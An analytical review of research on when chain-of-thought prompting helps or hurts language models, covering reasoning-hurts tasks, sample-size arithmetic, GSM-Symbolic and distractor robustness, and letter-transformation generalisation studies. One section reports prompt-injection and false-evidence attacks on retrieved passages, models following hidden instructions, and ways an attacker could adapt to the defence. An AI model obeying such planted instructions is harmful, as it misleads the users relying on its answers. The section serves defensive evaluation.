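Some losses are too large and too consistent to blame on scoring. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such losses using six tasks that psychologists know people do worse when they reason in words. For each task, they considered whether the reason people fail would also apply to a model. They judged that it would for three of the tasks, and predicted that chain-of-thought prompting would hurt performance on those three.

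In the first task, the model sees 15 made-up words that follow simple rules about which letter may come after which, and then has to say whether a new word follows them too. Half of the test words break the rules by a single letter, so guessing is right 50% of the time. People often learn to recognize such patterns without being able to state them, and some experiments find that asking people to state the rules makes them worse at recognizing them. In the second task, the model sees a photograph of a face and has to say which of five others shows the same person. All the faces fit the same verbal description, so describing the face helps very little.

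In the third task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. It goes through the list until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. One feature of the vehicles predicts the group 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a unique colour, so the model can look up the earlier feedback for that colour.

| Model | Made-up words | Faces | Passes needed for vehicles |
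|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% to 64.4% | 64.0% to 51.2% | 2.9 to 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% to 62.7% | 44.0% to 29.6% | 2.4 to 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% to 67.7% | 97.8% to 94.8% | 2.3 to 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% to 62.0% | 66.0% to 54.6% | not tested |

Again, each cell gives the direct-answering result first. Chain-of-thought prompting hurt performance in every case except Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the made-up words. The vehicle task is perhaps the most worrying for developers, because every correct answer was already in the prompt after the first pass. When GPT-4o answered directly, it typically got all ten right by the second or third pass. With chain-of-thought prompting, it stalled at around eight out of ten, about what the 80% rule would give. Liu and colleagues suggest that writing out reasons led it to rely on the general rule and neglect the recorded answers. A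 system that applies a company's policy and a list of exceptions might fail in the same way, though the study didn't test one.

The paper's best-known figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the made-up words, compares two different models on a subset of 440 of the 4,400 problems. GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%. GPT-4o scored 6.5 points higher on that subset than on the full set, a larger difference than randomly selecting 440 separate problems would normally produce. GPT-4o's 23-point loss on the full set when it reasoned step by step is better evidence.

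The researchers expected chain-of-thought prompting to do no harm on the other three tasks, which were spotting logical inconsistencies, judging the water level in tilted cups, and choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features. The 2024 version reports no negative effects on these tasks, but its results include some. For instance, Claude 3 Opus fell from 66.2% to 58.7% on one set of inconsistency problems, while GPT-4o gained more than 40 points on the same set. In the later version, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) more accurately call the effects on these tasks mixed.

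Liu and colleagues looked for tasks where the prompt was likely to fail, so their results show that large losses exist but not how common they are. They acknowledge that the psychological literature is not a representative sample of tasks and will miss failures unique to models.

### Learning a pattern from examples

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of CoT*, found losses from chain-of-thought prompting in a setting closer to everyday use. The prompt shows several inputs and outputs that follow one hidden rule, and the model must produce the output for a new input. The rule might transform a grid of symbols, change a list of numbers or translate commands into an artificial language. The examples contain no written steps, unlike the few-shot prompts of 2022, where each example showed the reasoning, and unlike those in the theory of Wang, Dong and Lei, where examples with steps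 make a rule easier to identify.

Zheng and colleagues found that direct answering beat chain-of-thought prompting by an average of 5.1 points across 16 models and nine datasets with 8,594 test items. They also report this as a relative advantage of 20%, which implies average scores of roughly 30% and 25%, so the tasks were hard for the models either way. Two more elaborate methods of written reasoning did worse than plain chain-of-thought prompting. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples, from 3 to 15, direct answering's lead grew as examples were added.

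They then tested one possible explanation, that the chain puts distance between the examples and the answer. To isolate the effect of distance, they had models write irrelevant text before answering, either Shakespeare sonnets or a countdown from a number such as 200. Accuracy generally fell as the text grew longer. Moving a real chain before the examples, so that nothing separated the examples from the answer, recovered much of the loss. But distance cannot be the whole explanation, because on two datasets the irrelevant text reduced accuracy less than a real chain did.

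The other cause Zheng and colleagues found is that models are bad at stating the rule. On two datasets with known rules, models were better at applying a given rule than at working it out from examples. When they answered correctly with a chain of thought, it was often in spite of the chain. On MiniSCAN, for example, models both stated the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their chain-of-thought answers were right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model also picks up the pattern without putting it into words, much as it does in direct answering, and that a wrong explanation interferes with this.

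Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. On three of the datasets, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 26.8%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 26.5% by answering directly, using about a thirteenth as many tokens. Two other reasoning models did considerably worse.

Many developers write prompts of this form. For example, they might paste in twenty customer messages, each with its correct category and no explanation, for the model to infer the pattern. Adding "think step by step" to such a prompt could well make the results worse. However, the datasets in the study are artificial puzzles with strict rules, while sorting customer messages depends much more on what the model already knows about language. The study is a good reason to test the added instruction on customer messages, but its tasks are too different to predict the size of any loss.

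Recent work suggests that such losses persist in newer models. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about simple physics or the scope of a phrase, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) examined questions about what other people believe or want, and found that long deliberation was correlated with failure. This could be because hard questions lead to long chains, but limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem.

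### How many questions a comparison needs

In Kurtulush's test on ARC-Challenge, Qwen 7B scored 90.5% with both direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting. The scores matched because chain-of-thought prompting corrected 39 wrong answers and made 39 right answers wrong. Together, these changes affected almost one answer in ten.

A paired comparison judges whether a difference in accuracy is real by looking only at flips, the questions answered correctly under one prompt but not the other. The remaining questions don't show which prompt is better. If the prompts are equally good, a flip is as likely to favor one as the other. McNemar's test, which Kurtulush used, checks whether the flips favor one prompt more than chance would plausibly explain.

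The number of questions this takes depends on the share of answers that flip, p, and on the net difference in accuracy, d. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 · √p + 0.84 · √(p − d²))² / d²

questions. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose that 30% of answers flip and that the chain really lowers accuracy by 5.7 points. Then p is 0.30, d is 0.057, and

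n = (1.074 + 0.458)² / 0.00325 ≈ 720.

Out of 720 questions, about 216 answers would change, roughly 129 from right to wrong and 87 from wrong to right. The expected difference between the two directions is about 41. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the difference would have a standard deviation of √216, or 14.7. The test requires a difference of 1.96 times that, about 29. Because the expected difference exceeds this threshold by about 12, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it.

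Smaller effects take far more questions, and so does a higher rate of flipping:

| Share of answers that flip | Net difference of 5.7 points | Net difference of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 240 questions | about 2,000 questions |
| 30% | about 720 questions | about 5,900 questions |

By this standard, even Kurtulush's 800 questions per benchmark are too few to settle whether the small effects are real. On MMLU, 18% of Llama 8B's answers flipped. At that rate, 800 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points, and the chance is lower under the stricter threshold Kurtulush used to account for 15 comparisons. The true effect behind the measured gain of 2.5 points could easily be zero or twice as large. A developer who tries both prompts on only 100 questions will miss a real loss of 5.7 points about four times out of five if 30% of answers flip.

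## Tests that change the input

The benchmark comparisons so far ran both prompts on fixed sets of questions. To test robustness, researchers also have to change the questions and measure whether accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting falls, and whether it falls by more or less than accuracy with direct answering. Only the comparison with direct answering shows whether the prompt itself adds robustness. Several prominent studies lack that comparison because the researchers did not run both prompts on both the original and the changed questions.

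*Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) found that changing the question generally affects a model's answers more than changing its written steps does. Changes to the question are therefore a sensible place to start.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, suspected that models scored well on GSM8K partly because its questions had leaked into their training data. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables, and they set conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a division to come out whole. They generated 50 new problems from each template and tested 25 models on them, always providing eight worked examples that included the steps.

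Most models scored lower on the new problems than on the originals, with drops of up to about nine points. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of problems, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B. Adding a clause that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer caused the largest drops in accuracy, of up to 65%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

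The evidence for the smaller drops is weak, because each model's original score rests on only 100 questions. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88.0% on the originals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the new problems, 82.1%, falls within that interval. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* reports significance tests for all 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the new problems, one did significantly better, and 21 showed no significant difference. As a group, the models tended to score lower on the new problems, but the evidence for this was also fairly weak.

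The new problems may also be harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original problem involves 62 toys, while the new versions have between 100 and 500, and larger numbers lead to more arithmetic mistakes. An ICLR blog post estimates from Phi-3.5-mini's results on plain addition that the model would get all three calculations in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. If other templates have the same flaw, it could account for much of this model's drop.

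Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers in the new problems are larger overall. They reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a method that gives each template its own difficulty, since 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight models showed a significant change, and for four of them the change was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. A non-significant result does not mean that a model is robust, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of five points would often go undetected.

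Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic mistakes should not count as failures of reasoning. This distinction matters for the debate about what models can do, but much less for a developer. If a system that adds up invoices makes more mistakes on large ones, its users get wrong totals whatever the cause.

The drop from irrelevant clauses, by contrast, was statistically significant for every model. The objection here concerns whether the clauses are truly irrelevant. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, did not release this part of the dataset, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on new clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 new clauses as truly irrelevant. One rejected clause mentions that an item was on sale at a different price last month, which a reader might take as the price to use. One accepted clause says that some of the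 boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls.

With the unfiltered clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. With the 117 clauses that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. Progress since 2024 cannot fully explain these smaller drops, because the test used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The larger drops seem to have occurred because the models acted on details that a reasonable reader might also have considered.

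The filter may have kept clauses that are unusually easy to dismiss, and 117 questions are too few to rule out a drop of a few points. The two models that judged the clauses often disagreed, and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about three times as many as GPT-5.5. Real users write ambiguous sentences, and the unfiltered results suggest that a model will often act on a stray detail. A system that handles orders or claims may therefore need to ask the user what a detail means.

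All of these tests used worked examples with steps. They show how changing the questions affects accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting, but they include no direct-answering results for comparison.

### New numbers under both prompts

Kurtulush filled this gap in 2026 by running both prompts on 800 GSM-Symbolic problems with new names and numbers. The last column of the table is the change divided by the model's original accuracy. The changes are calculated from unrounded scores.

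| Model and prompt | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | Change in points | Change as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, direct answering | 23.1% | 19.2% | −3.9 | −17% |
| Qwen 7B, chain of thought | 91.1% | 84.6% | −6.5 | −7% |
| Llama 8B, direct answering | 13.8% | 14.1% | +0.4 | +3% |
| Llama 8B, chain of thought | 73.6% | 79.5% | +5.9 | +8% |
| Qwen 32B, direct answering | 39.9% | 30.4% | −9.5 | −24% |
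| Qwen 32B, chain of thought | 93.8% | 90.1% | −3.6 | −4% |

On the new problems, Qwen 7B lost more points with chain-of-thought prompting than with direct answering, but a smaller share of its accuracy. Qwen 32B lost less with chain-of-thought prompting on both measures. Llama 8B did slightly better on the new problems than on the original ones under both prompts.

To choose between the prompts, a developer only needs to know which one is more accurate on the changed questions and by how much, and can ignore both measures of loss. From the original to the changed questions, the chain-of-thought gain went from 68.0 to 65.4 points for Qwen 7B, from 59.9 to 65.4 for Llama 8B and from 53.9 to 59.8 for Qwen 32B. These gains are large enough to make chain-of-thought the clear choice for all three models.

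The loss in points is more useful for predicting how many mistakes a system will make. On 1,000 problems like the new ones, Qwen 7B with chain-of-thought prompting would make about 65 more mistakes than its GSM8K score suggests, because its error rate rises from 8.9% to 15.4%. A team that checks wrong answers by hand would have nearly three quarters more to check. A developer who only compared the two prompts and picked the better one would miss this increase.

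The share of accuracy lost is useful for comparing how well an ability holds up under the change when the two prompts start at very different accuracies. Qwen 7B's accuracy with direct answering, for example, started so low that it had few points to lose. But shares become unreliable when accuracy is low. Llama 8B's 3% relative improvement with direct answering amounts to three more correct answers out of 800.

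None of these figures measures flips between the original and changed versions of the same question. GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates, so most of the 800 GSM8K questions have no counterpart among the new problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the new numbers, which could be why Llama 8B improved. Even if the questions were independent, sampling error could plausibly move the gain by about five points in either direction, and the shared templates make the uncertainty larger. The shifts of −2.6, +5.5 and +5.9 points are therefore weak evidence that chain-of-thought prompting makes a model more or less sensitive to new numbers.

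The test is much better evidence that the gain itself is real. If written steps had worked mainly by helping the models recall leaked solutions, the gain should have been much smaller on problems with new numbers, but it was not.

### Meaningless text before the question

In a deployed system, a question often arrives with earlier messages, retrieved documents or error logs, much of which is irrelevant. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested an extreme case in which the extra text is meaningless. They joined random strings of three to eight letters, such as "grfogdm", into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each, and placed one of these texts before each question as a separate message.

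Zhang and colleagues used 190 graduate-level science questions from GPQA and 500 questions from each of three other datasets: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; Humanity's Last Exam, which contains very difficult questions from many fields; and SimpleQA, which contains questions with short factual answers. Eight models answered with their reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts.

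Average accuracy usually changed very little. GPT-5.5's moved by at most 0.9 points on any dataset, and GPT-4.1 scored 78.0% on MMLU-Pro with and without the added text. But responses to some individual questions changed a lot. One question was to calculate 22 / 2 + 9. Without the text, GPT-5.4 first chose 19, then calculated 20 in its explanation and corrected its choice. With the text, it again chose 19, but wrote in its explanation that 11 + 9 = 19.

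To measure such changes, Zhang and colleagues start from the probability that a model answers correctly. Let sᵢ₀ be this probability for question i on its own, and let sᵢⱼ be the probability when text j comes first. With M texts, the average change for the question is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢM) / M − sᵢ₀.

Instability is the average size of these changes over all N questions, ignoring whether they are positive or negative:

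instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |ΔN|) / N.

Worst-tail degradation looks only at the harm. It is the average drop among the 10% of questions where accuracy fell the most. If m is the number of questions in that group and Δ₍₁₎ is the most negative change, then

worst-tail degradation = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍m₎) / m.

Suppose a test has ten questions. The added text lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 40% on one question, raises it from 30% to 80% on another, and does not affect the other eight. The average change is zero. Instability is 10 points, because two changes of 50 points are averaged over ten questions. Worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

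Because Δᵢ is an average over all ten texts, a question that one text makes easier and another makes harder may show no change. Instability therefore understates how much a particular text can change a question's difficulty.

Random variation pushes both measures up. If a model gets a question right half of the time, two batches of 20 answers will differ by about 13 points on average, even if nothing changed between them. Instability counts every such difference as a change, and worst-tail degradation is based on the questions with the unluckiest batches. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated experiments in which the text had no effect. They drew both the "before" and "after" answers from the runs without added text, calculated the two measures, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then subtracted each measure's simulated average from its observed value.

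For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, the observed instability was 6.5 points, of which 2.2 were noise, leaving 4.3. Worst-tail degradation was 30.7 points, of which 11.0 were noise, leaving 19.7. Zhang and colleagues caution that subtracting the noise does not give an unbiased estimate. They also used half of the answers to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the drop, which was 23.5 points.

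After the correction, worst-tail degradation ranged from 3.3 to 53.2 points. It was highest for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, where average accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. The questions affected also differed from model to model, and on MMLU-Pro the changes in one model were essentially uncorrelated with those in another. A developer therefore can't use a list of questions that one model got wrong to predict where a different model will fail.

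Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning stage, to think step by step. Each cell below gives the result with the ordinary prompt, then with chain-of-thought prompting.

| Dataset | Accuracy without added text | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 78.0% to 81.2% | 4.3 to 1.3 | 19.7 to 6.4 |
| GPQA | 57.3% to 64.1% | 5.6 to 2.3 | 22.7 to 3.7 |
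| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.8% to 4.6% | 1.0 to 0.8 | 5.4 to 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 30.4% to 32.2% | 3.1 to 1.7 | 11.8 to 7.6 |

This is better evidence of added robustness than the tests with new numbers, because it compares the same questions with and without the change, under both prompts, and allows for noise. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, chain-of-thought prompting removed most of the instability. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence, because a model that gets under 5% of the questions right can't do much worse.

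On SimpleQA, where recalling a fact takes few dependent steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by only 1.8 points but cut worst-tail degradation by about a third. A developer who compared the prompts only on clean questions might conclude that the written steps were not worth generating and miss this benefit.

The ordinary prompt asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", and GPT-4.1's responses to it on MMLU-Pro averaged 304 tokens, compared with 503 for chain-of-thought prompting. The experiment therefore compares a short explanation with a longer chain, and does not show how the model would have performed if it had given only an answer. It also covers only one model, and its estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 29 points around the 19.7-point figure.

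Models with adjustable reasoning showed a similar improvement. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to the low setting sharply reduced both measures on MMLU-Pro and raised accuracy without added text from 81.2% to 87.9%. But going from the medium to the high setting did not reduce worst-tail degradation for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At the high setting, GPT-5.4 made hardly any calculation errors, but it still sometimes misread the question or applied the wrong rule.

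Ten tokens of random strings were enough to cause some instability, and so were ordinary webpages. The problem therefore does not depend on users pasting in 10,000 tokens of gibberish, which few will do. For GPT-5.4, the highest instability came from a conversation in which the model had already answered 20 unrelated questions. Zhang and colleagues report chain-of-thought results only for the random strings. This kind of conversation would be a good next test because it is close to how people use chat assistants.

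### Typing errors and distracting sentences

Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, tested changes that look more like ordinary user input. GPT-4o rewrote arithmetic problems to include typing errors, look-alike characters such as "î" for "i", swapped neighbouring words, words replaced by others that sound the same, or irrelevant sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered them with a standard prompt, which contained only the question, and with a chain-of-thought prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems.

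| Change to the question | Standard prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | not given |
| Typing errors | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% |
| Words out of order | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2% | 79.0% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 58.9% | 58.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting did better with four of the five changes, by 1.5 to 6.8 points. It made no real difference with irrelevant sentences, which did by far the most damage. Some of those sentences may have been ambiguous, like most of the new clauses for GSM-Symbolic. If so, the written steps would have included the unwanted detail in the calculation.

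The first row is missing a figure, so we cannot tell whether chain-of-thought prompting reduced the loss. On MultiArith, chain-of-thought prompting scored 96.3% on questions with typing errors, while the standard prompt scored 90.5% on clean ones. Typing errors are unlikely to have helped, so much of this lead must be the usual gain from chain-of-thought prompting on arithmetic. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably often wrote out steps under the standard prompt too, without being asked, because it scored 75.7% on the clean GSM8K questions, far above the direct-answering scores that Kurtulush measured.

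Results for three stronger models were mixed. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, GPT-4o scored 79.1% on questions with typing errors using the standard prompt and 70.9% using chain-of-thought prompting. On questions with look-alike characters, it scored 71.7% with the standard prompt and 78.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 84.7% on questions with typing errors using the standard prompt and 79.5% using chain-of-thought prompting. Each score is based on 254 questions and has a margin of error of about five points, so these results do not show a consistent advantage for either prompt.

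Correcting the input first may be a better way to handle typing errors. Correcting the errors in GSM8K questions in a separate step raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 69.1% to 73.8%. Asking the model to correct and answer each question in a single prompt left accuracy at 69.1%, and on AQUA it did worse than no correction. An ordinary spell-checker was less dependable. It raised accuracy on MultiArith from 87.0% to 92.1% but lowered it on another set from 89.2% to 86.4%. Mu and colleagues point out that a spell-checker can replace an important word with the wrong one.

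### Checking references before answering

Many deployed systems search for documents and put them in the model's prompt. This exposes the model to false information and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model inside a document. Wang, Hosseini and Feizi (2025) designed a prompt for this situation in *Chain-of-Defensive-Thought*. The prompt's worked examples number the reference passages, identify which are relevant and which are reliable, and only then give the answer. In one example, a passage gives the next number in a sequence as 11, while two others give 10. The written steps identify those two as reliable, and the answer uses only them.

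The researchers tested 18 models on 100 questions from each of two datasets, Natural Questions and RealTime QA. Each question came with ten passages from a web search, and in the attacks the last passage contained either a hidden instruction or invented evidence for a wrong answer. These are some of the results on Natural Questions, with the standard prompt first and the defensive prompt second:

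| Model | No attack | Worse of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60% to 63% | 3% to 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% to 59% | 13% to 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% to 60% | 16% to 51% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62% to 69% | 45% to 55% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% to 59% | 60% to 59% |

Across all 18 models, the defensive prompt raised accuracy under the worse attack by an average of 27.5 points on Natural Questions and 19.9 points on RealTime QA. Without an attack, it raised accuracy by only 1.3 points on average, so here too a test on clean inputs would have shown almost none of the benefit. The gains were largest for models that followed the hidden instructions under the standard prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already performed well and gained nothing, while Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 65% to 58% on RealTime QA.

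The accuracy figures are somewhat generous because a response counts as correct if it mentions the right answer anywhere, even if it also mentions the attacker's answer. With the defensive prompt, GPT-4o's responses still included the attacker's phrase on 20% of the Natural Questions items under prompt injection, down from 91%. Some of those responses may have mentioned the phrase only to reject it, but software that shows users the whole response would still show them the phrase.

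Wang and colleagues present their method as an extension of chain-of-thought prompting, but they did not compare it with a plain request for steps. Unlike the standard prompt, theirs also tells the model to identify reliable passages and includes an extra worked example with an unreliable one. The warning that passages may be unreliable might account for much of the improvement, even without written steps. Testing this would require two more prompts, one that asks for ordinary steps and one that gives the warning and the extra example but asks only for the answer.

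The attacks were also fairly simple, since the corrupted passage always came last and the attackers had not adapted it to the defence. Someone who knew how the prompt worked could write in the corrupted passage that it is the only reliable source, or corrupt several passages so that they are consistent with one another.

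## Models trained for controlled tests of unfamiliar problems

The models in the previous tests learned from huge collections of text that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, so it is hard to know how unfamiliar a changed question is. The training data may contain thousands of similar ones. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models on an artificial task, so they knew every example the models had seen. The models failed almost completely on unfamiliar problems, and the researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage". But they did not test direct answering on the same problems. In later experiments that made this comparison, models trained with chains did far better on unfamiliar problems than models trained without them.

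### Rotating and shifting letters

The task is to apply one or more operations to a string of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. (The paper's formal definition shifts letters the other way, but its training examples move the first letter to the end.) The operations are labelled only F1 and F2, so the model has to learn from examples what each one does.

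Most experiments applied two operations in a row to four-letter strings, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. To rotate APPL and then shift it, the model writes a chain containing the rotated string, NCCY, and the code for the remaining operation, then gives the answer, CCYN. The standard model was a transformer with four layers and about 68,000 parameters, trained only on these problems.

The model got 100% of the outputs exactly right on pairs of operations from its training. Zhao and colleagues also trained it on three of the four possible pairs (rotate-shift, shift-rotate and shift-shift) and tested it on the fourth, rotate-rotate. It got 0.01% right, although it had been trained on rotation as both a first and a second step. Even those few correct answers may be coincidences. In a similar test, the researchers traced the correct answers to strings such as ANAN, which becomes NANA whether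 rotated or shifted. Only 26 strings have this property, about 0.006% of the total, so a model that always shifted when it should have rotated would also score 0.01% after rounding.

One model trained only on rotate-shift problems had to rotate HUSP twice. In its chain of thought, it correctly wrote UHFC after the first rotation, but then shifted the letters to get HFCU instead of rotating them back to HUSP. Models trained on rotate-shift also gave correct answers to shift-rotate problems despite writing the wrong chain, because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. The researchers then added an operation that reverses the string. The order of shifting and reversing does affect the result, and models trained on one order scored 0% on the other.

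Changing the length of the strings caused similar failures. A model trained on four-letter strings failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters, and still tended to write four-letter answers.

To find out whether larger, broadly trained models behave the same way, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, that is, continued their training with new examples of these problems. The table gives the share of outputs that were exactly right.

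| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair of operations | 100% | 100% |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Pair only partly covered in training | 0% | 0% |
| Pair of operations absent from training | 0% | 0% |
| One operation instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three operations instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.30% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

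Models recovered quickly after fine-tuning on some of the new problems. In one experiment, the researchers varied the share of new data up to about 0.06%, and a small share was enough to raise accuracy steeply. If that is a share of all 456,976 strings, the largest amount tested was fewer than 300 examples. Zhao and colleagues describe such fine-tuning as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. But so few examples cannot cover every string, so the models must have learned something that also worked on strings missing from the new data. When the letters themselves came in unfamiliar arrangements, fine-tuning helped only if the new examples closely resembled the test strings.

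### What the failures are evidence of

Every model in the study wrote a chain of thought, so the results cannot show whether chains made the models more or less robust. A model trained to answer directly might have failed on the same problems and on others too.

The training data also made failure likely. If every training problem is rotate-shift, the codes never vary, and a model can score 100% while ignoring them. With the three training pairs, a shift always follows an initial rotation, so the model can learn to shift after rotating without reading the second code. A wide range of training text contains the same operation in many more combinations, so such shortcuts fail more often. The chain-of-thought gains that remained when GSM-Symbolic changed the numbers in its problems suggest that broad training teaches models something more general, at least for school arithmetic.

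The fine-tuned models had this broader training, but the test gave them little chance to use it. A model may have learned to rotate an alphabet without having learned what F1 means. Fine-tuning also ran for 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples of one narrow task, which may have made the models less flexible. Describing the operations in words, without any fine-tuning, would have been a better test of how these models handle an unfamiliar request.

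The noise test has a different weakness. The researchers inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question, and some of these edits changed the correct answer. In one example, they deleted one of the two operation codes, which turned a two-step problem into a one-step problem. The model failed there because it could not handle a new length, which the other tests had already shown.

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that applying a fixed operation to letters is computation, not reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or abandon a bad one. Goedecke also doubts that we can learn much about far larger models by studying one with about 600,000 parameters, and complains that the paper faults models for failings that people share.

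The objection about size is now weaker. The version that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026 includes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, as well as the two fine-tuned models, and all of them fail in similar ways. However, a model trained only on letter strings learns nothing else, whatever its size, so increasing the size does not make up for the narrow training. The other two objections matter more to the debate about what counts as reasoning than to developers. Many deployed tasks, such as calculating a refund, are also fixed procedures. People make mistakes on them too, but that does not make a system that gets them wrong any more useful.

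Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their strings lack the richness and ambiguity of ordinary language. They also acknowledge that nobody can properly measure how far a question is from a commercial model's training data, because that data is secret.

### An upper bound on error

The paper's main theorem concerns a model trained on one distribution of problems and tested on another:

R_test ≤ R_train + Λ · Δ + O(√(log(1/δ)/n)).

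R_test and R_train are the model's average errors on the two distributions, and Δ is the distance between them. Λ is a constant, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The last term accounts for random variation in the sample of training examples.

Zhao and colleagues use the theorem to support the claim that chains of thought fail when problems differ from the training data. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, and that limit can rise with Δ while the error stays the same. The argument also doesn't use any property of chains of thought, so it applies equally to direct answers.

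The paper's upper bound on error is too high to be informative for its own tests of new combinations. The proof measures distance by total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. It sets Λ to 2B, where B is the largest possible error. When a model is trained on rotate-shift problems and tested on rotate-rotate problems, the training and test problems do not overlap, so Δ is 1. The bound is then 2B plus other terms, and 2B alone is twice the largest possible error.

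The proof, in an appendix, has another gap. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n random measurements is likely to be from the true average. The inequality works for a model chosen before anyone draws the examples, but training selects a model because it does well on those examples. Suppose a model has memorised its 10,000 training examples, so its error on them is zero, but gets everything else wrong. With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula in the proof would put its error on new problems of the same kind at no more than about 1.2%, when the true error is close to 100%.

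This gap affects the version of the bound at the end of the proof, which uses the error measured on the training examples. The theorem in the main text uses the true average error on the training distribution. It holds when distance means total variation, but its last term is unnecessary. The researchers could have gotten a valid bound from measured errors by using examples kept out of training or a result that covers every model training might have produced.

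According to a second theorem, the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. Its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination independently multiplies that chance by a factor below one. This assumption already implies exponential decline, so the theorem gives no further reason to expect it.

### Training with and without written steps

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) compares step-by-step reasoning with direct answering. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-4B to transform strings made from six symbols, using five operations: reversing, rotating, substituting, duplicating and removing duplicates. Some copies learned from examples with written steps, and others from examples with only the answer. They tested both groups on problems of different lengths,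 with 500 problems per length, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Training problems | Output | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Direct answer | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| One step | Chain | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three steps | Direct answer | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Three steps | Chain | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
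| Three and five steps | Direct answer | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |
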